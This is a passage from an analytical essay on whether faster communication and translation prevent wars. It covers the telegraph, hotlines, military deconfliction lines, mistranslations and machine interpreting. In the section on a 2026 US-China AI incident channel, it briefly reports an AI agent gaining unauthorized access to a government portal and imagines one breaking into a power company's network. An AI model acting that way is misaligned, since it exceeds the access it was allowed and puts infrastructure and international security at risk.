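The historian David Paull Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, contrasts cases like this with others in which delay seems to have helped. In November 1861, an American warship stopped the British mail ship *Trent* and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the southern states that had broken away from the Union. The first transatlantic cable had failed in 1858, so the news took more than two weeks to reach London, and the British demand for the envoys' release took about as long to travel back. By then tempers had cooled somewhat, and the Americans let the envoys go.

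Nickles argues that the telegraph gave foreign ministries more control over ambassadors, who had often used their distance from home to soften their instructions. The telegraph also shortened crises, which left ministers less time to calm down and exposed them to public anger at its height. Telegrams were also expensive, sometimes garbled, and sometimes read by foreign governments.

Fast communication did little to prevent war in the crisis of July 1914. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum and declared war by telegram five days after sending it. Emperor Wilhelm of Germany and Tsar Nicholas of Russia then telegraphed each other directly in English, which both spoke well. Their first telegrams crossed in the early hours of 29 July. That evening, after another message from Wilhelm, Nicholas cancelled an order for general mobilization. The next day, his ministers and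 generals persuaded him to restore it.

The two rulers had a fast private channel and a common language, but these gained them less than a day. Nicholas could not be sure that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary, and his generals feared that any delay would leave Russia unprepared. Berlin also sent Vienna conflicting messages. On 30 July, while the German chancellor was urging Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, the head of the German general staff telegraphed his Austrian counterpart to mobilize. The Austrian foreign minister is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin.

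Historians disagree about whether a slower crisis would have given diplomats time to find a way out, and one case is too little evidence to settle the question. Skeptics point out that mobilization plans and railways largely determined how fast events moved, and that some leaders were willing to risk war anyway.

Claudia Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) shows what a better test could look like. It compares cotton prices in New York and Liverpool before and after a lasting transatlantic cable opened in 1866, and finds that the gap between them narrowed. Merchants traded cotton every day, so there were many prices to compare. Wars between states are so rare that a similar study of a single cable would have almost none to count. A study of many cables would include more wars, but governments and companies laid cables along routes that already mattered for trade or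 empire, so the selection problem would return.

No study described here isolates the effect of cheaper communication on war between states, and there seems to be no such estimate elsewhere, for hotlines or the telegraph. Any percentage reduction in the risk of war attributed to faster messages is a guess.

### Mobile phones and violence within states

Studies of mobile phones come closest to a proper test, but they concern violence inside states. In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into small squares and compared mobile coverage with the locations of organized violence. Violence was substantially more likely in squares with coverage. Since companies build networks where people live and have money, they allowed for population, wealth and other differences, and also tried methods meant to isolate changes in coverage unrelated to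 conflict. They think phones helped armed groups recruit and coordinate.

Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq, where better mobile coverage reduced insurgent attacks. They followed the network's growth between 2004 and 2009 and compared the level of attacks before and after new towers came into service, both across whole districts and in the areas around the towers. Phones may have made it easier and safer for civilians to inform on insurgents, and easier for the authorities to listen in.

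The disagreement may come partly from where researchers get their data on violence. The Africa study relied largely on news reports, and reporters hear about more attacks in places where witnesses have phones. Weidmann later compared news reports from Afghanistan with American military records and found this kind of bias, which could explain some of the Africa result. The Iraq study used military records, which depend less on whether a witness can call a journalist.

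The difference may also be real. In Iraq, a large foreign army was ready to act on civilians' tips and could intercept calls, while many African governments had far less capacity to do either. Cheaper communication could therefore have helped rebels in Africa and their enemies in Iraq. Neither case involved two governments trying to reach each other, so the results aren't evidence about whether Wilhelm and Nicholas would have done better by telephone. They do show that cheaper communication within each side can change a conflict, even if the two sides never communicate with each other.

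## The record of hotlines

In 1914, Wilhelm and Nicholas could reach each other within hours by ordinary telegraph. Kennedy and Khrushchev could communicate little faster in 1962, when both had nuclear weapons. On 26 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that suggested a way to end it. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate the letter, encode it and cable it in parts, and the last part reached Washington almost 12 hours later. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that the man would not stop on the way.

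The next day, Khrushchev had another message read on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. It demanded more than the letter had. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers trying to guess from two contradictory messages what Moscow wanted.

Communication between Kennedy and Khrushchev suffered from distrust as well as delay. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, point out that Khrushchev had falsely promised Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba, which made every existing channel between them suspect. A faster link could fix the delay, but Khrushchev could have sent the same false promise over it.

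### The link that opened in 1963

The United States formally proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. According to Miller, the memorandum was their first bilateral arms control agreement.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teletype machines, which print typed text at a distance, rather than a red telephone. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected them, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Text gave the leaders a little time to think and left an exact record of what each had said. Operators tested the machines every hour, although the leaders might not need them for years.

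The two governments agreed to add satellites in 1971 and fax in 1984, and an email system began work in January 2008.

The political rules mattered as much as the equipment. The link was for private messages between heads of government in emergencies, so it bypassed the foreign ministries. This saves time, but in the 1967 crisis, Miller notes, the leaders exchanged messages so quickly that an important meeting between diplomats played no part in their decisions.

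The hotline's designers hoped it would help prevent a war and, if one broke out anyway, help the two sides agree to limit or end it. Nobody has tested the wartime uses. Miller cites the Australian scholar Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the link would probably not survive a large nuclear exchange.

### June 1967

The best-documented use was during the Six-Day War. On 5 June 1967, Israel attacked Egypt, a Soviet ally. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, opened the hotline and asked several times whether President Johnson was at the other end. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between the two men over six days. Miller counts 20, possibly because the Americans also used the line to resend a letter from their secretary of state.

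Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting, and Johnson replied in almost the same words. Each promised to press his own allies. In May, by contrast, Kosygin had taken five days to answer a letter from Johnson, had blamed him in advance for any Israeli attack, and had ignored his next letter.

The hotline was most clearly useful on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship. Egypt was already accusing the United States of flying missions for Israel, so Soviet officers could easily have misread the flight. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

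Theory predicts that a quick message will help in a case like this, where neither side wanted a clash and Soviet forces in the area could watch what the aircraft did. But Johnson mentioned in his message that Washington had also informed the Soviet embassy, so Moscow would have received the explanation anyway, though somewhat later. There is also no sign that Soviet forces were about to respond.

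Two days earlier, Johnson had used the hotline to deny Egypt's accusation and invited Kosygin to check the position of the American fleet. Kosygin then told the Egyptian ambassador that he did not believe the charge. He explained that Soviet intelligence had seen nothing unusual and that Johnson had personally given his word. Because Kosygin could check the claim, it was not pure cheap talk, and we can't tell how far he would have trusted Johnson's word alone.

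The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June. Israel had accepted a ceasefire but was still advancing in Syria. Kosygin warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, which could lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast but replied calmly over the hotline that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also asked Kosygin to help him reach the Syrian government, which had expelled the American diplomats, and Kosygin did. The fighting ended that day.

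Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline made the crisis worse. Simon and Simon see the same messages as evidence that the two leaders could contain their distrust. Either way, Kosygin could have sent his threat through the embassy. Israel stopped once it held the Golan Heights and was under heavy American pressure. The hotline may have brought that pressure a few hours sooner, but little in the documents suggests that the superpowers would have gone to war without it.

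### October 1973

By the time Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had held two summits and exchanged 55 messages. According to Simon and Simon, the two leaders exchanged 30 more that October, but only eight went over the hotline, because ordinary diplomatic channels were by then faster.

Brezhnev first used the hotline on 23 October. The two governments had negotiated a ceasefire, but Israel had kept fighting and was cutting off an Egyptian army. Brezhnev wrote of Israeli "treachery" and hinted that Nixon knew more about it than Brezhnev did. Nixon replied quickly, took responsibility for Israel's conduct and promised that the ceasefire would hold. The leaders sent five hotline messages that day, but the fighting continued.

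On 24 October, Brezhnev sent the most alarming message of the crisis through the ordinary channel. He proposed sending a joint Soviet-American force to the area, and added that the Soviet Union might go alone if the United States refused. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert in response. Brezhnev then waited eight hours for a written reply. By most accounts Nixon was asleep, and Henry Kissinger and other officials ordered the alert and drafted the reply in his name.

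Soviet memoirs suggest that Brezhnev had not intended his letter as a threat. If so, the Americans misread it when judging what the Soviets would do next. Faster or more reliable equipment would not have prevented that mistake.

Brezhnev used the hotline again on the evening of 26 October. He expressed surprise at the alert and asked Nixon to keep his promise to act jointly. Nixon answered at 1 a.m. and again seven hours later, when he reported that Israel had let a supply convoy through to the trapped army. This was what Brezhnev most wanted, but Washington had its own reason to save that army, since it wanted Israel to win without destroying Egypt's forces.

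### Threats and a lie

Leaders have also used the hotline for purposes its founders did not intend. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a message from Nixon to Moscow. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, as Miller notes, that they sent it over the hotline "to keep up the pressure".

In December 1979, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter used the hotline to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops in, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. A few days later, Carter told a television interviewer that this was false and that the invasion had changed his view of Soviet aims more than anything else the Soviets had done.

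Brezhnev's false statement therefore probably reduced his credibility with Carter. Theories of reputation rely on this penalty to deter lying, but it did not deter Brezhnev. He had already committed an army, and one more lie would have added little to the damage.

### What does a hotline add?

Leaders went on using the Moscow link after the late 1960s, when other channels were as fast or faster. Simon and Simon report that, with one exception, both governments had a faster channel whenever the link was used. The standard account, that a hotline helps because it delivers information quickly, doesn't explain this continued use.

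Simon and Simon, whose study the University of Birmingham hosts, argue that using the hotline symbolizes trust. A leader who picks it up starts behaving as though the rival were trustworthy, and so invites the rival to do the same. They call this "altercasting", a sociological term for changing your own role in order to change somebody else's. They expect it to work if both leaders see the situation as a crisis, keep the exchange private, and don't already trust each other personally.

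If two rival states agree to reserve a channel for emergencies, each may respond to a message on it even when it would otherwise ignore the other. Some of the evidence fits this idea. Kosygin stopped making accusations when he moved to the hotline, and Brezhnev returned to it in 1973 after his trust in Nixon had broken down.

There are several reasons for doubt. Simon and Simon acknowledge that they chose two crises that ended well, and they had few Soviet sources. Leaders also turn to the hotline when danger is greatest, and the danger alone might make them more careful and polite. In both crises, the trust weakened within days as Israel kept fighting.

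Bargaining theory raises a more basic problem. If a rival believes whatever comes over the hotline, it is the best place to send a bluff. Its messages stay credible only while neither side uses it to deceive the other. Simon and Simon partly avoid this objection because the trust they have in mind is only a belief that neither side wants to start a nuclear war. The two sides' interests largely agree on that question, so free talk can be credible even without a symbol. The hotline may still help by drawing both leaders' attention to the outcome they both want, much as the peacemaker's message did in the laboratory.

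Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reviewed hotlines as a possible cause to fund. It found a clear theory of how they could help but little empirical evidence that they do. Evidence is hard to gather because governments have never published a full list of uses, they choose which messages to release, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the link. Founders Pledge classified about 86% of the hotline messages from 1967 as crisis management and about 5% as threats, but messages meant to calm a crisis may fail to do so. In some dangerous moments, there is no sign that anyone used the hotline. One was the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack.

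The review argues that a hotline could still be worth having if it survived the start of a nuclear war. Suppose there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and one nuclear war in five grows from a limited war that kills a million people into one that kills a billion. If a sturdier hotline stopped only one in a thousand of those escalations, the chance of escalation would fall from 20% to 19.98%, saving an average of 0.01 × 0.0002 × 1 billion = 2,000 lives a year.

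The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, though, and the review leaves open whether hotlines reduce the risk of escalation or increase it. If they increased it by the same amount, the calculation would give 2,000 additional deaths. The review therefore suggests simulated-crisis experiments in which some teams have a working hotline and others don't. It also recommends finding out why China so often fails to answer.

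### Calls that nobody answers

China and the United States agreed on a direct link between their leaders in 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials spent hours trying to reach senior people in Beijing. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

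The Americans were also calling ordinary contacts in the foreign ministry and the army, and those calls went unanswered too. A special line would not have helped if nobody in Beijing was yet willing to talk, though writers often describe the episode as a failure of the hotline.

On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China openly refused. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to resume military communication in November 2023.

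One possible reason for this silence is that an officer on duty is not allowed to say anything until the party leadership has agreed on a position. A government may also stay silent to show anger or to keep its rival worried. Chinese officials have also argued that a crisis line is like a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. If American pilots know that a phone call can smooth over an accident, they may fly closer to China.

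A crisis line could cause more crises if it made rival states more willing to take risks. Suppose two states have 10 close encounters a year, each with a 2% chance of leading to a serious crisis. A good crisis line might halve that chance to 1%. But if it also made both sides so confident that they had 30 close encounters a year, the expected number of crises would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. Nobody knows whether crisis lines affect behaviour this much, but the possibility means that a government can have strategic reasons not to answer, even when the equipment works and staff are available.

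North Korea has repeatedly cut off its hotlines with South Korea, sometimes in protest. The first opened in 1971, and officials use the lines for routine daily calls when they are working. North Korea stopped answering in February 2016 and resumed in January 2018. It cut the lines on 9 June 2020 in anger over leaflets that activists were sending across the border, and a week later it blew up the two countries' joint liaison office. It restored the lines in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over a military exercise, resumed in October, and stopped again in April 2023.

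Cutting a hotline sends a message only because the line is useful. When North Korea cuts one, it loses a way to explain its own accidents, although the loss is small and it can reverse it in a day. The risk is that the line will be down when tension is high and an accident would be most dangerous. Separate channels reduce this risk. The American-led United Nations Command has its own telephone line to the North Korean army at the border, which remained in use after the North stopped answering the South in 2023.

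An agreement to set up a hotline also doesn't guarantee that one will exist. India and China reportedly agreed on one in 2010, but ten years later, according to Miller, disagreements over the details still seemed to be holding it up.

### Lines between militaries

Most newer lines connect officers or officials below the level of heads of government, who use them to deal with stray aircraft, ships on a collision course and shells that land in the wrong place. Both sides usually want to avoid such accidents, and the people on the line don't need to settle the underlying dispute.

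Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, when an American-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State there. On 20 October 2015, the American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum that provided for a hotline between them, though Miller dates the line to 2016. The line connected an American air operations centre in Qatar with the Russian command in Syria. Officers used it regularly, at times daily, to keep their aircraft apart.

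On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops they had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called the hotline to warn them, but waited to speak to his usual contact. The American investigation found that he waited 27 minutes, during which the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. The coalition stopped once it received the warning, but the call would have saved more lives if the officer had told whoever answered.

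In April 2017, the United States used its military hotline with Russia to warn that it was about to fire missiles at a Syrian air base where Russians were stationed. Russia announced that it was suspending the arrangement in protest, but the two militaries, which both still had aircraft over Syria, were soon using the hotline again.

On 7 February 2018, several hundred fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a position in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called the Russian command, which told them the attackers were not its people. The Americans then bombed the attackers and killed many of them. The Russian answer was misleading at best, since many of the attackers came from Russia. But it also made it easier for Russia not to respond to the bombing, because the Russian command had already disowned the fighters. An honest answer might have saved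 the mercenaries' lives, or it might have turned the attack into a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

The Indian and Pakistani armies' directors of military operations have had a hotline since 1971, and their staffs normally talk every week. In February 2021, the directors used it to agree to restore a ceasefire along the line that divides Kashmir, but secret talks between more senior officials had prepared the way. The ceasefire largely held for four years.

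The line did not prevent the fighting of May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Indian officials say they told Pakistan soon afterwards that they had hit only militant sites, not military ones. Pakistan did not accept this, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days. India's message probably arrived promptly and in plain English, but Pakistan had no reason to regard a strike on its territory as a misunderstanding.

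On 10 May, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the ceasefire held, and the directors spoke again on 12 May. President Trump said the United States had mediated, and Pakistan thanked him, but India said the two armies had settled the matter directly. Each country also said the other had asked for the ceasefire.

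American officials had been telephoning both governments, so the directors' call probably did not persuade them to stop. But two armies firing at each other need to stop at the same moment, and the directors could agree on a time and give the orders. The hotline also let India accept a ceasefire without admitting that it had accepted a mediator.

A government can easily fail to use such a line even when it has a harmless explanation to offer. In an earlier accident, on 9 March 2022, India fired a cruise missile, without a nuclear warhead, that landed in Pakistan. By all accounts, India did not use the line to warn Pakistan, and it publicly acknowledged the error only two days later. The delay had nothing to do with the cost of a phone call. Admitting an accident is embarrassing, and officials may want to find out what happened before they say anything.

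### A channel for AI incidents

The September 2026 agreement between China and the United States extends the idea of a hotline to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the similar texts that the two governments published. The White House text, from 25 September, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel "for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's text, from the next day, uses "AI" in both places. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

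The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the term does not appear in the Chinese text or in *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

The difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence." But researchers usually reserve the word for systems that far surpass people, and an official who read it that way might think the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary AI system. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

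China and the United States had already held their first conversation about AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American officials announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

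US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to take the dialogue further. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plans included sharing methods for testing AI systems and setting up the direct alert channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

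Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). It is unclear whether this discussion of AI was the promised exchange. As of early December, there seems to be no public confirmation that officials held a separate session or that the channel has opened.

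The channel could be useful for the same reason as the line in Syria. In June 2026, an AI agent made by OpenAI gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If a similar agent, built by an American company, broke into the network of a Chinese power company, both governments would want Beijing to know at once that nobody had ordered it.

But the United States would send the same message if it had ordered the attack and wanted to avoid retaliation. To be convincing, it would have to add something Beijing could check, such as the agent's activity logs, the method of entry, or help in shutting the agent down. Such details could reveal the company's secrets, or weaknesses that American intelligence would rather not disclose. The two governments could agree in advance on what an alert must contain, which would make it harder for either to send a bare denial. Both governments would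 also need people on duty with permission to answer.

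## The record of translation, by people and by machines

A person or a machine would also have to translate an alert sent from Washington to Beijing. In the three best-known international disasters that popular accounts of translation blame on a single mistranslated word, a better translation would probably not have changed the outcome. These cases therefore give little support to the idea that accurate machine translation could do a lot for peace.

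### Three famous mistranslations

In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945, the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told Japanese reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. Dictionaries of the time translated the word as "ignore" or "treat with silent contempt", and American translators chose "ignore". On 6 August, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

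*Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (Naimushin, 2021) traces the claim that a translator caused the bombing of Hiroshima to a 1950 article by Kazuo Kawai, a Stanford lecturer. Kawai argued that Suzuki had used the word *mokusatsu* only to withhold comment. In 1968, a linguist at the US National Security Agency blamed the translator for not telling readers that the word was ambiguous.

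The rest of Suzuki's answer makes this hard to believe. In the American translation, he said his government saw no important value in the declaration and would "ignore it entirely and resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war". Replacing "ignore" with "withhold comment on" would not turn that statement into a request for more time. Japan's own news agency, Domei, also used "ignore" in its English version. The day before, it had reported that Japan would fight to the bitter end.

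Suzuki's spoken words are less certain, because a Domei translator in the room remembered him answering "No comment". But Washington had better evidence of Japan's position than the press conference, because American codebreakers had read a telegram of 12 July in which the Japanese foreign minister told his ambassador in Moscow that Japan would fight on as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. Even Japanese ministers who wanted peace would not accept terms that left the emperor's fate open. On 25 July, the day before the declaration, the US Army had also issued the order to use the bomb. President Truman could have cancelled the order if Japan had accepted the terms, but a vaguer refusal would probably not have led him to do so.

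Nikita Khrushchev's "We will bury you" is a different kind of case, because the interpreter translated the words correctly. Khrushchev said it to Western ambassadors at a reception in Moscow on 18 November 1956, and several of them walked out. He had just told them that history was on his side, and a listener who knew Marx might have recalled his line that capitalism produces its own gravediggers. "We will outlast you" would have been less literal but closer to what Khrushchev later said he meant. The U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records him explaining that communism was bound to replace capitalism, and that he had never meant a physical burial.

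The phrase continued to cause trouble even after Khrushchev explained it. He explained it to journalists in Washington during his September 1959 tour of the United States, but three days later, at a banquet, the mayor of Los Angeles told him he would never bury America. Khrushchev put aside his speech and replied furiously. The interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Khrushchev then began quoting proverbs in Ukrainian, which Sukhodrev didn't speak.

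The phrase caused bad feeling but no crisis. Western governments had stronger reasons for alarm in November 1956, when Soviet troops had just crushed an uprising in Hungary and Moscow had hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France over the Suez Canal.

In the third case, the two texts did differ. In May 1889, Italy and Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. Article 17 of the Italian text said that Menelik "consents" to use the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers. The Amharic text said that he could do so. The treaty declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority.

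In October 1889, Italian prime minister Francesco Crispi notified other governments of the article, and Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate. Menelik discovered the difference in 1890, when Queen Victoria and Kaiser Wilhelm II replied to letters he had sent them himself.

Rubenson and Giglio disagree about who was responsible, though neither thinks that a translator simply misunderstood a word. Rubenson (1964), in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty*, blames the Italian negotiator, Pietro Antonelli, who knew some Amharic and had written the Italian draft. Giglio (1965), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, replies that Antonelli and Menelik had agreed in conversation that the article was optional. In this account, Antonelli trusted the oral agreement and left the Italian draft as it was, and Crispi then exploited the draft against Antonelli's advice. Rubenson (1966),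 in *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē*, answers that Antonelli could hardly have missed what his own draft implied.

Clearing up the discrepancy did not settle the dispute either. According to documents Rubenson cites, Crispi told Antonelli in December 1890 that Menelik must explicitly accept Italian representation abroad. In January 1891, Menelik offered to keep the article as it stood in Amharic or to repeal it. So both governments had known what the two texts said for five years when Ethiopia defeated the Italian army at Adwa in 1896, in a war over whether Italy would control Ethiopia.

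A reliable translation of the Italian text would still have helped Menelik in 1889, because he could have refused to sign. Cheap machine translation could give similar protection to any government with few linguists of its own. A reliable translation might not have prevented a war in Menelik's case, since Italy was already expanding inland from the Red Sea and could have looked for another pretext.

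### When a gap between languages helps

After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese plane and landed on Hainan in April 2001, China demanded an apology before it would release the crew. The United States thought the Chinese pilot had caused the collision and refused to accept blame. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history, State Department official Darryl Johnson recalls that the Americans were willing to express regret but not to apologize. The two sides negotiated a letter line by line.

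The resulting letter, Prueher (2001), *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, said that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and the pilot's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, saying you are "very sorry" about a death does not necessarily mean you caused it.

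China had wanted the word *daoqian*, a formal apology. The American embassy's Chinese version used *feichang baoqian*, "extremely sorry". According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase*, Chinese state media used *shenbiao qianyi*, which expresses a profound apology but can suggest that the speaker has reservations. The two governments had negotiated entirely in English, which was unusual. A senior American diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that this gave them "a little more wiggle room" because China was free to make its own translation (*Some Chinese Are Reading U.S. Letter for What It Is*, 2001).

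Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation* argued that the negotiators would have had a much harder job if both countries had spoken the same language. Bargaining theory suggests why. Incompatible public promises about territory can lead to war, but two leaders can both keep incompatible promises about an apology if each country's public reads a different version.

This did not fool everyone. Some Chinese readers found the English letter online, and one student dismissed the affair as "a word game". The deal also faced an obstacle besides the wording. Johnson recalled that the talks almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, because the Chinese leadership had not delegated the matter to anyone else.

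Diplomats call this technique constructive ambiguity. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* defines it as choosing words ambiguous enough for both sides to accept without giving up their contradictory positions. The technique can work in one language but is easier with two.

UN Security Council Resolution 242 is the most famous example. The Council adopted it unanimously on 22 November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which could mean all of them or only some. The French text says "des territoires occupés" ("from the occupied territories"), which most naturally means all of them. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* (1977), a note in a law journal, points out that the two texts are equally authentic and concludes that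 the Council's records do not show whether it intended a complete withdrawal.

The English text left out "the" on purpose. Lynk (2007), in *Conceived in Law*, recounts that Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, insisted on omitting "the" and "all" from an American draft, and that the British ambassador, Lord Caradon, used the American wording in the resolution. The Israeli ambassador said that Caradon tried to insert "the" but the Americans and Israelis refused.

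The delegates stated their incompatible readings openly. In the UN Security Council's *Mideast situation* (1967) debate, India said before the vote that the text required withdrawal from "all the territories". Caradon answered that each delegation could have its own interpretation but only the resolution itself would bind them. After the vote, Eban said that any word missing from the text had been left out deliberately. The Soviet Union agreed with India, and France said that the French version left no room for doubt.

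The ambiguity allowed 15 governments to agree on principles and send an envoy. It also postponed the hardest question, and Lynk argues that it let Israel claim to comply while keeping and settling much of the land. By 2007, Israel had fully returned only one of the five captured territories, the Sinai. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* similarly argues that constructive ambiguity prolonged and ultimately doomed the Oslo peace process. But a clearer resolution might not have passed. In July 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text that required full withdrawal, and both Israel and the Arab delegations rejected it.

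These cases suggest that ambiguity is more likely to help when nobody has to act on the disputed word and when both sides know about the ambiguity. China could release the crew without deciding whether it had received an apology, but Israel could not withdraw from "territories" without deciding which ones. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* argues that ambiguity can do good when all sides consent to it. At Wuchale, Menelik did not know that the two versions of the treaty differed, so the difference could not help him reach a compromise.

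Governments can also answer a clear proposal ambiguously. Israel said in late September 2025 that it accepted an American plan for Gaza, and Hamas said the same in early October. Sachs (2025), in *Peace in the Middle East*, pointed out that Hamas's reply contradicted the plan on who would govern Gaza and did not mention disarming. President Trump treated both replies as agreement, and a ceasefire began within days. Sachs thought even a partial ceasefire would be extraordinarily good, but warned that the vagueness left the causes of the next war in place.

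### Why the recipient translates on the hotline

Some messages should be unambiguous, because a leader in a crisis may need to know exactly what a rival is threatening. It therefore helps that each side of the Moscow–Washington hotline writes in its own language and the recipient translates.

The rule lets leaders choose their words in the language they know best and send them without waiting for a translation. The recipient can use translators it trusts not to soften or sharpen the message, and it can check their work against the original. When Kosygin's warning arrived on 10 June 1967, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was at the White House that day, checked the Russian text and confirmed that it mentioned military action. If Moscow had sent only an English version, the Americans could not have told whether the threat came from Kosygin or from a translator.

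The drawback is that the sender doesn't know how the message will read in the other language. If Moscow had sent a sentence about burying capitalism that was clear in Russian, an accurate translation made in Washington would still have alarmed the president. A sender can reduce this risk by avoiding idioms and explaining plainly what it wants the recipient to do.

### What cheap translation did for trade

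The best evidence that machine translation changes behavior comes from online shopping. In 2014, eBay began using a new system to translate search queries and item titles, including from English into Spanish for buyers in Latin America. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu compared American sellers' exports to the affected countries with their exports elsewhere, before and after the change. They found that the new system raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. The effect was larger for items with longer titles and for inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if language had been the obstacle.

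This is good evidence about the effect of making messages easier to convey, because eBay introduced the system for many buyers and sellers at once, regardless of their circumstances. But it is weak evidence about war. A buyer and a seller both want the sale to go through, while rival governments may want opposite things. eBay also discourages sellers from lying by letting buyers leave bad reviews and claim refunds, but no platform compensates a government when a rival breaks a promise.

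Governments have always been able to hire interpreters for a summit. Cheap translation is more likely to make a difference where no interpreter is available, such as on the bridge of a ship or in a command centre at night. It could also let officials read far more of what their rivals publish. Its usefulness in these cases depends on how often the machines make mistakes, and what kind.

### How accurate are the machines?

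Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial interpreting systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All interpreted from English into Chinese while the speaker was talking. The recordings were a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and a live interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Two experienced interpreters scored the results, weighting errors in meaning by how much they would mislead a listener.

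The best system conveyed the meaning of the prepared speech about as well as the better human interpreters, but no system came close to them on the interview. People speaking without a script change direction mid-sentence and rely on context. With the interview, the machines were more likely to lose track of what the speaker was talking about or distort the meaning, and they sometimes produced nonsense. The human interpreters also left things out, but they tended to choose omissions that preserved the main point.

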